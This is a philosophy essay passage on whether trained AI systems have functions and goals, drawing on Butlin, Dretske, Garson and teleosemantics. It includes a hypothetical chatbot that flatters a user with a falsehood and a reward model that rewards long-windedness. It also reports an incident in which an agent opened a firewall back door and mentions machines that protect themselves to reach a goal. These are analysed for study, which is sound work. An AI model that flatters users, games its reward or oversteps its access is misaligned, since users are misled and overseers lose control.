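However, he does not count every stabilised outcome as what he calls a *task function*. The outcome must also be *robust*, which means that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of outside conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder meets this requirement, since it can lose its balance in the wind, recover, and still get the nuts. A ball that shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it fails because it shakes in the same way whatever is happening around it. The two-action system also has only one situation to respond to, so lighting the lamp is not yet a task function, even though training has stabilised it.

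The leak is not on Shea's list. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a reason for this exclusion, which might otherwise look arbitrary. Natural selection and learning both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes, whereas a leak builds nothing. This is a decent reason, but it leaves open whether gradient descent is the kind of learning that belongs on the list. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) includes it. The paper derives the standards by which a language model succeeds or fails from its training. It considers both next-word prediction and the later stage in which a second network, the *reward model*, learns what people prefer and scores the language model's answers.

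### What training shares with natural selection

Butlin gives the most careful argument for extending the idea to machines. He finds five elements in both natural selection and learning from feedback. One of his examples is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, and his comparison applies to it roughly like this:

| Element | Natural selection | Training AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
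| An entity whose features stay or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | The labelled collection of images |
| Inputs | The conditions that face a new generation | The image the network receives |
| Outputs | What the organisms' traits do | The probabilities the network gives to the 1,000 categories |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms leave | The correct label, which fixes the size of the error |

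In both columns, the feedback determines which features last. AlexNet comes to have a certain pattern of internal activity when it receives a picture of a panda. Weights through which this pattern leads to the label "panda" reduce the error, so training tends to preserve them. On Butlin's account, the function of a feature is to bring about whatever effect caused training to preserve it, so these weights are for labelling pandas. (He thinks that having a goal takes more than this, and that AlexNet has none.)

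*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) fits gradient descent into a similar scheme, in which the learning rate controls how much the network varies from one step to the next. The steps are large while the predictions are poor and shrink as they improve. Similarly, in the two-action example, the first reward raises *a* by 0.5 and the second by only about 0.27. Training changes a network less as it performs better, which is roughly what it means for the network's features to last because of their effects.

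### Retention without copying

The table has a population in one column and a single network in the other, which many philosophers consider a serious difference. The philosopher Justin Garson has tried to remove the requirement for copying, but his theory still requires a population. In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) proposed that a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearers reproduce or last, compared with others in a population. Nerve cells do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections. If an infant keeps using a piercing cry because it brings its father more often than a softer one does, that is enough, for Garson, to give the cry a function.

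But rocks outlast one another too. On a beach the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that rocks scattered on a beach are not a population, because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then imagined rocks that do, first in a pile where they grind each other down in the waves, and then in a rockfall where they smash into one another. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) therefore adds that the members of a population must affect one another through their use of some common resource, as animals do round a pool of water. Rocks that crush their neighbours do not meet this condition, because they do not take anything that their neighbours were using.

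Requiring copying would not have avoided the problem. Garson cites an imaginary machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more easily, so they multiply, but their smoothness has no function. His new condition may not rule out this case either, since a bearing in a gap presumably keeps other bearings out.

Rival actions easily meet the condition. The two-action system can do only one thing at a time, so any increase in the probability of A lowers the probability of B. Weights do not meet it as easily, because a weight has only one value at any moment, and the values it might have had do not exist and so cannot compete with it.

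Larger parts of a network sometimes compete. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the way people add hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its examples, so it got all of those right and did badly on new sums. Much later it developed a general method. The network contained both for a while, and then the memorising machinery disappeared. If the training also penalised large weights, as such training often does, the two were also competing for a limited total amount of weight. This looks very much like Garson's differential retention.

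### Calculated changes

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in where new variants come from. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, but gradient descent calculates which way each weight should move. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* raises this as an objection to counting gradient descent as selection.

The two-action example makes the objection more precise. Suppose the system receives A as the correct answer, as in supervised learning, instead of a reward. The loss is −log P(A). One step of gradient descent with the same learning rate moves a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, so P(A) rises to about 0.73, exactly as it did with the reward. But this time the system need never have done A. The tendency grew because somebody had already worked out the answer, not because A had lit the lamp.

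Gradient descent also does not check whether a change has reduced the loss. For example, if a network has a single weight w and a loss of w², the slope at w = 1 is 2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 0.8, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. A learning rate of 1.1 instead moves the weight from 1 to −1.2, and the loss rises to 1.44. Gradient descent keeps this harmful change and calculates the next step from the new weight, whereas natural selection tends to remove such changes.

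Goldstein and Levinstein reply that none of this matters to theories that explain content by function, because both processes are forms of optimisation and both create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. But optimisation must involve more than reducing some quantity if it is to create functions. Gradient descent reduces a model's error, but rocks in a rockslide also reduce their potential energy as they roll downhill, and they have no functions.

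A better reply is that etiological theories explain why a feature has lasted, so how it first arose matters little. Even if some chemical made useful mutations more common, hearts would still have lasted because they pumped blood. Similarly, after the first step of supervised learning, the system's new tendency affects its error, and the tendency lasts because the error is low. If it had raised the error, later steps would have reversed it, provided the learning rate was small enough. Developers often add a cruder kind of selection by training several versions of a network and keeping the one that performs best in tests.

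Another reply, perhaps the strongest, is based on Millikan's second clause. According to Garson, the philosopher Brandon Conley uses this clause to explain the functions of connections between nerve cells in the brain. Such a connection has no ancestors, but the brain has a mechanism whose function is to produce useful connections. A connection that this mechanism produces in the right way has a derived function, as does the cuttlefish's new pattern on the aquarium tiles.

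The same reasoning seems to apply to weights. People devised gradient descent to produce networks with low error, and they keep using it because it does. The weights it produces then have the derived function of keeping the error low, whether the procedure reached them by trial or by calculation. Butlin similarly observes that every real form of learning has a function of its own, which it gets from evolution or from design. No one made the hillside to bring rocks down, so the rockslide gets no function this way.

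The etiological definitions therefore differ on whether training gives an AI system functions. Neander's does not apply, since a network has no genotype and no inclusive fitness. Millikan's first clause applies only if we broaden the idea of a copy, as Mann and Pain do for the rat's lever presses, and even then it suits actions better than weights. Garson's definition covers rival actions and probably some rival mechanisms inside a network. Training as a whole can confer functions under Wright's conditions, Shea's account of learning and Millikan's second clause. Of these three, only Wright's conditions also give the gas leak a function.

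### Functions that come from people

AI systems are also products, and products usually get their functions from people, as a watch spring does from a watchmaker who knows what springs do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, describes Hurshman's (2024) argument that units in an opaque neural network, one whose workings its makers do not understand, cannot get functions this way. The engineers want the whole network to do something, but they have no beliefs about what a particular unit contributes, so they cannot have intended that contribution.

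The conference paper accepts that engineers know little about the parts but denies that they need to know more. It defines *deployment functions* in two stages:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

The paper's example is Roman concrete, which the Romans wanted to last in seawater. It did, because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking, though the Romans could not have known this. The paper contends that forming those structures was still the minerals' function, since it served the Romans' purpose for the concrete. In the same way, a unit deep inside a network can have a function that no engineer has thought about, regardless of what happened in training.

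Garson points out that a theory that explains mental representation by functions cannot then explain functions by anybody's intentions, because intentions are themselves mental representations. This circularity is a difficulty for a theory of human minds, but much less of one for a theory of AI systems, because the intentions belong to people and some other theory can explain those. Shea, too, accepts intentional design as an alternative basis for task functions.

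The case for deployment functions rests on three requirements for a theory of what AI systems represent:

1. *Normativity.* A part must be able to malfunction, and not merely to do something different.
2. *Misrepresentation.* A part whose job is to carry information about something must be able to get it wrong.
3. *Explanatory relevance.* Functions must help with what researchers want to know when they study a network's internal workings, which is mostly how the parts contribute to the jobs people now use the network for.

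*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* grants that etiological functions meet the first two requirements, but argues that they fail the third because training may have stabilised a part for a different job from the one it does now.

Normativity is harder to explain for deployment functions than the paper allows. If a part has a function only when it contributes to the system's purpose, then a part that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Cummins's account had the same problem with the diseased heart. The paper describes a malfunctioning part as one that fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but it is unclear what contribution is characteristic of a single unit in a network. A diseased heart belongs to the same type as billions of healthy ones, whereas a faulty unit may have counterparts only in other copies of the same network, which will usually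 have the same fault. Saying that the unit should do what it did before it went wrong would appeal to its history.

### A chatbot trained to please

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers and then offers it to the public as a source of facts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this kind of training as teaching language models to tell people "what they want to hear". A user has read that people use only a tenth of their brains and plainly hopes it is true. When the user asks whether it is, the chatbot says yes.

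If functions come from deployment, the chatbot has malfunctioned, because its function is to give facts and it gave a falsehood. If they come from training, and agreeing with people is what raised its ratings, it has performed its function. If it had instead told the user bluntly that the story is a myth, it would have done the job the company deployed it for but failed at the one it acquired in training.

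The two views also differ on the chatbot's parts. Suppose one part detects the user's opinion and steers the answer towards it. In the historical view, this part has a function and performs it well. In the deployment view, it has no function when the chatbot is giving facts, and only interferes with that task.

On the historical account, a chatbot's function depends on which features of its answers raised their ratings. True answers often please people, so the two features tend to occur together, as warmth and weight do in a polar bear's coat. If the raters checked the facts and marked down errors, truth helped to explain which tendencies lasted, and giving true answers would be at least part of the chatbot's function. If they rarely checked, the tendencies lasted mostly because the answers sounded right. An engineer could investigate this by comparing the ratings of dull but true answers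 with those of appealing but false ones.

Training can also give a system more than one function, and these functions can conflict. The chatbot learned first to predict text and later to please raters, who don't always prefer the most likely next word. Garson accepts conflicts of this kind. He suggests that an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also a function, acquired during a person's life, of attacking healthy tissue. Deployment functions can conflict too. If the company's real aim is to keep people talking, the answer about brains achieves the company's purpose but not the user's.

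The deployment function is the right standard for a customer with a complaint, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to prevent the next bad answer. She can use it to identify the answer about brains as a failure, since the chatbot is supposed to give facts, but to predict when another will occur she would look at what raised the chatbot's ratings. Predicting failures is among the researchers' aims listed in the case for deployment functions, so this counts against the claim, made in the same case, that etiological functions lack explanatory relevance.

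Training can also preserve traits that nobody wanted. A reward model often does the scoring, and it may have quirks. Suppose it scores long answers slightly higher, although the people whose preferences it learned from did not care about length. Whatever makes the chatbot long-winded then persists because it lengthens answers, so in the historical view lengthening them is its function. It has no deployment function, since no one designed, deployed or used the chatbot to be long-winded. Searle could accept deployment functions without changing his mind about machines, because they are only people's purposes extended to their tools. But long answers were nobody's purpose, so he would have to deny that producing them is a function.

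## When does a system with functions also have goals?

A heart is for pumping blood, but it is not trying to do anything. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart does not look for another route for the blood. But a cat waiting at a mousehole will move to a different hole when it hears scratching there. The cat has a *goal*, an outcome towards which a whole system directs its outputs. Philosophers call anything that pursues goals an *agent*.

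Bostrom's warning is about agents. A network's weights may have the function of labelling pandas, and a chatbot may have the function of pleasing its raters, but it does not follow that either would look for a way round an obstacle.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks that the thermostats and snake plants in his home are arguably goal-directed, and that even the water cycle might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much stricter view, the standard conception, which ties agency to intentional action. It adds, however, that some beings seem to be genuine agents without being capable of intentional action. Searle also takes a strict view, requiring real motives.

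### Wright on goal-directed behaviour

Besides his analysis of functions, Wright gave an analysis of goal-directed behaviour, which he adapted from the philosopher Charles Taylor. As Koons (1998) states it, behaviour B occurs for the sake of an outcome G when two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A cat crouches beside a mousehole because crouching there tends to catch mice. Crouching also flattens the grass, but that is not why the cat crouches, so flattening the grass is not its goal.

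A heart's beating tends to move blood, and hearts beat because beating moves blood, so the heart meets both conditions of this analysis, just as the cat does. We can reasonably say that a heart beats for the sake of moving blood, but the analysis cannot explain how the heart differs from the cat.

Wright's analysis also excludes some obvious goals. *Discussion: Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* objects that it cannot handle behaviour aimed at something impossible. An alchemist heats lead in order to make gold. Heating lead has no tendency to produce gold, so the behaviour fails Wright's first condition, even though making gold is clearly the alchemist's goal. The natural repair is to appeal to the alchemist's belief that heating will work. But if every goal required a belief, Searle's argument would rule out goals in machines before anyone had examined one. It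 seems better to accept that people can have goals through their beliefs, and to ask whether there is a simpler way to have goals, without beliefs.

Learned behaviour is the obvious place to look for goals. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Operant behaviour, such as a rat's lever presses, is shaped by its own past results, unlike a reflex such as a blink at a puff of air. Ringen (1976) found limited support for Skinner in Taylor's account of goals, and *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* concludes that Wright's analysis supports him too: the rat presses the lever because pressing brings food.

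By the same reasoning, the system with two actions and a lamp has a goal, since it does A because A has brought a reward. That is a strong claim to make about a pair of numbers. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* itself finds signs that the ordinary idea of a goal is closely connected with belief and desire, and the two numbers don't seem to provide either.

### Dretske's bird

Dretske's account of action asks for more than Wright's. He thought that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and he tried to say what this means without taking thought for granted. For a system's output of type B to be an action, three things must be true:

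1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the system's surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly *because* R-states correlate with E.

Butlin illustrates the conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one and finds it good to eat, and after a few such meals the visual state leads to pecking. If that state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded, and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. So the correlation with red pellets helps to explain why the bird now pecks. Dretske held that the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, though whether every goal involves representational content is a separate question.

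The requirement of learning rules out thermostats, whose designers wired the link between temperature and heating. It also rules out the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change, but the plant did not learn the response. Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin thinks it isn't enough to answer that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. He suggests that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew, and then grants Dretske's claim that learning is required.

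In 1993, Dretske wrote that this requirement made genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. This was odd, because he had already discussed learning in neural networks himself. His claim seems hard to defend for present systems, which acquire nearly all their abilities in training.

### AlexNet and DQN

The image classifier AlexNet passes Dretske's test. Its internal "panda" pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation AlexNet learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. On Dretske's account, AlexNet's labelling of pandas therefore counts as an action.

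Butlin considers this a mistake in the account. AlexNet does its job, as a heart does, but it doesn't pursue anything. A follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very simple agent and that our reluctance to call it one is only a habit of speech. Butlin's case therefore depends on finding a real difference between AlexNet and a system that does pursue something.

His example of such a system is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and responds with the moves a human player could make with a joystick. Its makers trained it on one game at a time, and when it learned a new game, it lost the ability to play the previous one.

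In training, AlexNet receives the right label for every picture, whereas DQN receives only the change in the score and the next screen, never the right move. The change in the score can mislead it, because a move that earns nothing may be the only way to reach the part of the game where it can score points. DQN's moves also affect what it sees next, while AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next. Finally, AlexNet does well by getting each picture right, but DQN does well only if its score is high over a whole stretch of play.

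### How a reward travels backwards

DQN learns from later points by estimating a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then plays on. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move it adjusts the estimate for that move in proportion to the *temporal-difference error*,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward that the move has just earned, s′ is the state it leads to, and a′ is whichever action has the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is roughly the move's new estimated value minus its old one.

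In an example game, the player starts in a hall and can either pick up a coin, which earns 1 and ends the game, or go through a door, which earns nothing and leads to a room with a chest. Opening the chest earns 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate by half the error.

The first time the system goes through the door, it learns nothing from doing so, because the estimate for the chest is still 0. Then it opens the chest. The error is

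10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10,

and the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The second time it goes through the door, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5,

and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. From then on, a system that takes the action with the highest estimate will walk past the coin. After many games the estimate for the chest approaches 10 and the estimate for the door approaches 9.

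The system has to try things at random now and then. If it had happened to take the coin first, its estimate for the coin would have risen to 0.5, and without random tries it would have kept taking the coin forever.

Going through the door has never earned a point, but the system does it because it leads to the chest. This gives it *instrumental value*, the worth of an output as a step towards later success. The discount factor, γ, controls how much that later success counts. If γ were 0, the estimate for the door would stay at 0 however often the system found the chest. The estimate approaches 10γ, so with enough experience the system comes to choose the door over the coin if γ is greater than 0.1.

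### Butlin's instrumental view

From this contrast Butlin derives what he calls the *instrumental view*. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

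Butlin warns against treating learning and instrumental value as two separate ingredients. A robot whose programmers gave it the quickest route through a maze takes steps that have instrumental value, but it did not learn to take them. AlexNet learned its outputs, but not for anything they make possible later. An agent must have learned to produce its outputs *because* they help over the whole episode. (Butlin therefore denies agency to a system that learns by supervised learning to copy every move of an agent. That verdict makes history matter a great deal.)

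The system with the lamp has no goal. It faces what computer scientists call a bandit problem, in which choices never change the situation. It can learn which action brings the most reward, but it cannot use one action to prepare for another. A program that works out a perfect plan from a map its programmers supplied is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

Agents can exploit later rewards without an explicit record of what leads to what. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many games to the end, records the total reward that followed each action, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest averages. It never represents that the door leads to the chest, but where the door leads still affects the totals, and Butlin thinks that is enough for the system to have goals.

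He also holds that a system stays an agent after its engineers switch learning off, because the same kind of explanation still applies to its outputs. A system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

On this view, features of a system, such as its weights, have functions, but only the whole system has a goal, because only the whole system plays a game from start to finish. Butlin adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

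This gives Häggström a better answer to the rockslide than the one he offered. His chess program learned to double its rooks because doing so helped it to win later, and a rook's position on the c-file matters in chess only for what it leads to. Neither rocks nor the coronavirus have learned anything. If programmers had instead entered the same numbers by hand, the program would play the same moves but, according to Butlin, have no goal.

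Spiders are a harder case for Butlin's definition, which requires learning. A young spider can spin a good web without having learned how. The web is useful only because it will catch flies later, and natural selection has shaped the spinning for this instrumental value. Butlin says that his proposal still needs testing on animals, and that classifying most of them as agents would count in its favour. Spiders may qualify as agents because of other things they learn, but it would still be strange to say that a spider has no goal when it spins.

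### Are language models agents?

Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents. A model's guesses during that training don't change the text it receives. No guess can make a later one easier, so the model cannot learn to use one word to prepare for another. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay on LessWrong, likewise contrasts predictors that get feedback immediately with game-playing systems that may need thousands of steps before any reward.

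A language model writes a paragraph by adding its own words to its input, one at a time, so an ability to plan ahead would be useful to it. Some translation programs do compare several complete sentences before choosing one. Butlin does not count this as agency, because they choose the most likely sentence, regardless of how it would affect their later input. But he says a chatbot might become an agent if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible answer and judge which conversations were going well. It could then choose answers based on how they would affect the rest of the conversation.

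He returned to the subject in a later paper, "The agency in language agents", which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists among his publications. A *language agent* is a language model inside software that gives it a memory, a means of acting and a loop that keeps asking it what to do next. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate, Butlin's later test is whether a system's sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. He goes through four kinds of system:

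- A plain chatbot is a borderline case. It depends on whether what the model picks up from the text in front of it amounts to systematic learning.
- A chatbot that reinforcement learning has adjusted to people's ratings is an agent, in a limited way.
- The characters in Smallville, a simulated town from 2023, are agents. Each of its 25 characters has a biography, a list of goals and a store of memories, from which the model periodically draws general lessons. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions.
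- Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts in order to do better, is an agent without any doubt.

When a language model writes an answer, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the answer is rated once it is complete. Training can therefore favour an opening sentence that receives no separate rating but leads to a better ending. If the training episode ends with the answer, however, training cannot favour an answer because of the question it leads the user to ask next.

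Developers now also train language models by reinforcement on much longer tasks. To fix a fault in a program, a model may search through files, read some of them, change a few lines and run a test, and the reward may depend only on whether the final version works. Opening a file doesn't fix the fault, but it changes what the model reads next, and training makes the model more likely to open the right files because runs in which it opened them tended to succeed. This meets both of Butlin's conditions from 2022. The training usually resembles Monte Carlo control more than DQN, because it credits earlier steps with the final reward, but Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control. By his test, then, such models are agents, and his 2022 verdict still holds only for models without such training.

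Others reach less definite conclusions. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, found that the best language models were not yet agents, but thought they might become agents with an architecture like Smallville's and some further modules. Chai and Railton (2026) write of systems that exercise "some degree of agency", meaning a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

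### Goals without desires

Butlin does not conclude that language agents want anything. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes his use of an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man called Radioman has a state of mind that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. Radioman sees no value in this, and it is unrelated to anything else he cares about. Quinn's readers generally feel that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, and Butlin infers that a real desire must do more than combine with beliefs to produce behaviour.

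Butlin holds that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. People, for instance, drop desires that keep frustrating one another. The Smallville characters lack such processes, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini disagree, arguing that language agents have desires on nearly every leading theory of desire.

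We don't need to decide between them to answer the question of danger. Anyone who wanted a silent house would have to lock the radios away from Radioman, whether or not his condition counts as a desire. Searle may be right that machines have no real desires, but he also needs the claim that only real desires can drive a system towards an outcome, and Radioman is a counterexample to that claim.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

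Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that a single test for agency is enough. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. ChatGPT, for example, starts only when someone prompts it, so it lacks even a minimal degree of autonomy, and a model that produces only text has no efficacy. Giving the same model tools and running it in a loop changes both scores.

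Dung calls a system *minimally* goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many different situations and maintains them despite disturbances, so that treating it as having a goal helps to predict what it does. All living things meet this definition, even bacteria, but a pocket calculator does not because there is no state it keeps seeking.

*High-level* goal-directedness also requires the system to represent how valuable various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. DQN instead assigns values directly to actions, which psychologists would call habit. To distinguish habit from goal-directed behavior in animals, they make a reward worthless and see whether the animal stops working for it.

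The game with the coin and the chest can be used in the same way. Suppose training is complete, with estimates of 9 for the door, 10 for the chest and 1 for the coin, and somebody then empties the chest. Apart from random experiments, the system will go through the door six more times before the estimate for the door falls below 1. A system that kept a separate record of where the door leads and what the chest holds could change one entry after finding the chest empty and take the coin in the next game. It would be a better planner and harder to divert from what it was pursuing.

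Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead with such a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung replies that this is only high-level goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and accept or reject them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted in one way or another.

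The tests give roughly these results:

| System | Dretske's conditions | Instrumental view (2022) | Minimal goal-directedness | Models the outcomes of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Arguably | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Next-word predictor | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Language model trained on long coding tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

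The row for the next-word predictor is disputed. Dung thinks the best way to predict such a model is to credit it with the goal of predicting text accurately. But a system with that goal would have reason to write dull, repetitive text, so that the next word was always easy to guess. Next-word training never rewards this, because the model's guesses have no effect on the text it has to predict. Accurate prediction is the standard for each output the model produces, as the correct label is for AlexNet, and it seems clearer to call that a function.

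### Coherence and the best explanation

A system might plan each action well and still achieve nothing because each action undoes the last. Shea (2025) thinks that theories of AI agency have neglected this problem. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, he argues that agents need ways of making their goals work together. His summary of the paper, *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. If they kept switching between putting food first and putting reputation first, they would end up with little of either.

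A system with one score to maximise, like DQN, has no such conflict. Language agents have more to reconcile, such as a user's request, a developer's rules and habits from training. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that it is a mistake to treat them as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls, its outputs are partly random, and a small change of wording can alter what it does.

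Those weaknesses are real, but training on long tasks tends to reduce them, because an agent that keeps undoing its own work will seldom earn the reward at the end. An agent also doesn't need a single lifelong goal to do damage, since keeping one goal for an afternoon is enough to do whatever damage is possible in that time.

Dennett's approach avoids questions about inner mechanisms. Taking his *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly given them. If this predicts a chess program's behaviour better than any other method we can manage, then the program has goals in the only sense Dennett recognises. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people working on AI safety ask how much sense it makes to treat systems as agents, instead of whether they will "be agents".

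Treating a system as if it had goals can be useful in practice. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, which describes language models as acting as though they had goals of their own, cites a report from researchers at Alibaba that one of the company's AI agents had connected to an outside address and in effect opened a back door in the firewall. For a security officer, supposing that the agent had a goal might be the quickest way to predict what it would do next. But a single episode fits many goals, and a clumsy attempt at one can look like a skilful attempt at another. The agent's training history or internal mechanism could help to choose between them.

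Testing for goals by whether they predict behaviour is also a little too permissive. A marionette can behave exactly as if it wanted to cross the stage. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude it by requiring that the explanation of a thing's behaviour not always depend on someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. The marionette fails this requirement because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain its every movement. Searle's automatic door also fails, or nearly does. A coding agent meets the requirement, since no developer had any view about which file it would open at its fortieth step.

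### Agency for the living and the social

Some philosophers would deny that any of these machines are agents. One group holds that an agent must have a place among others who treat it as answerable for what it does. Butlin accepts a condition of this kind for assertion. According to PhilPeople's summary, "AI Assertion", which he co-wrote, holds that only something others can sanction can make assertions. This condition is plausible for assertion, which depends on trust and blame, but much less plausible for goals, since a leopard can hunt without anyone's recognition.

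Another group reserves agency for living things. An influential 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues requires an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its own activity and to regulate that activity by norms. These norms come from the organism's need to keep itself alive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar because without sugar it will fall apart. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines whether ChatGPT and similar models are agents. Such models do badly by the 2009 definition, because nothing they write repairs or feeds them, and engineers keep them running.

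The need to survive may well matter for whether anything can be good or bad *for* a machine. It matters less for whether a machine can be dangerous, because DQN pursues points even though it has nothing to keep alive. A bacterium's goals follow from its need to survive, whereas the machines Russell described protect themselves in order to achieve some other goal.

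## Can a system have goals and yet represent nothing?

Butlin defines goals by learning, feedback and instrumental value, and sets aside questions about representation. This would help anyone who thinks a machine could be dangerous without understanding, because by his definition DQN would still pursue points even if Searle is right that nothing inside a program means anything.

However, Butlin built his account on Dretske's, and Dretske thought that the states that guide an action represent something. Whether a system can have a goal without content therefore depends on what gives a state its content.

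### How functions make room for mistakes

Many philosophers think that a state which could never be wrong does not represent anything. This is a problem for the simplest theory of representation, on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, it represents *a cat or a small fox*, and she has made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every other mistake, so a better theory has to exclude small foxes from what her belief represents.

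Functions offer a way to do this. A heart can fail to pump even though pumping is its function. Similarly, a state whose function is to occur when a cat is there can occur when there is only a fox. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain content in terms of function.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. In general, if a system whose purpose is to achieve E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival and C is an eagle overhead.

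A monkey's alarm call can be wrong nearly every time and still mean "eagle". Suppose missing an eagle is 1,000 times as bad for a monkey as looking up needlessly. A call is worth making whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000, although clouds will prompt most such calls. The false alarms do no good, and the call has lasted because of the few times there was an eagle.

A false belief can also lead to success. A thirsty monkey sets off for a dried-up stream, believing it has water, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but Papineau argues that the belief has not performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

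This is relevant to Searle's view that a computer's states get their meaning only from the people who interpret them. Papineau accepts that meaning depends on interpretation in a sense, but for him a monkey interprets the eagle call by acting in a way that suits the presence of an eagle, such as looking up. If the monkey had to interpret the call by having a further thought about eagles, that thought would need interpreting too, and so on for ever. The regress stops because the monkey interprets the call by acting, which doesn't require an outside interpreter to understand anything.

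### What is the frog's signal about?

A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. Allen recounts in *A Tale of Two Froggies* that frogs will also swallow lead pellets that move past them at the right speed and distance. A signal from the frog's eye to its brain triggers the tongue. If the signal represents food, it misrepresents the pellet, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, it is accurate even though the pellet isn't food.

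In Dretske's theory, a state R *indicates* a condition C if C obtains and, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is 1. A state therefore can't indicate something false, but it can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

This leaves at least two candidates for the function of the frog's signal. The signal helped the frog's ancestors by indicating food, and it indicated food by indicating that something small, dark and moving was there. Dretske saw a similar problem in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. Anybody with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is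 no oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

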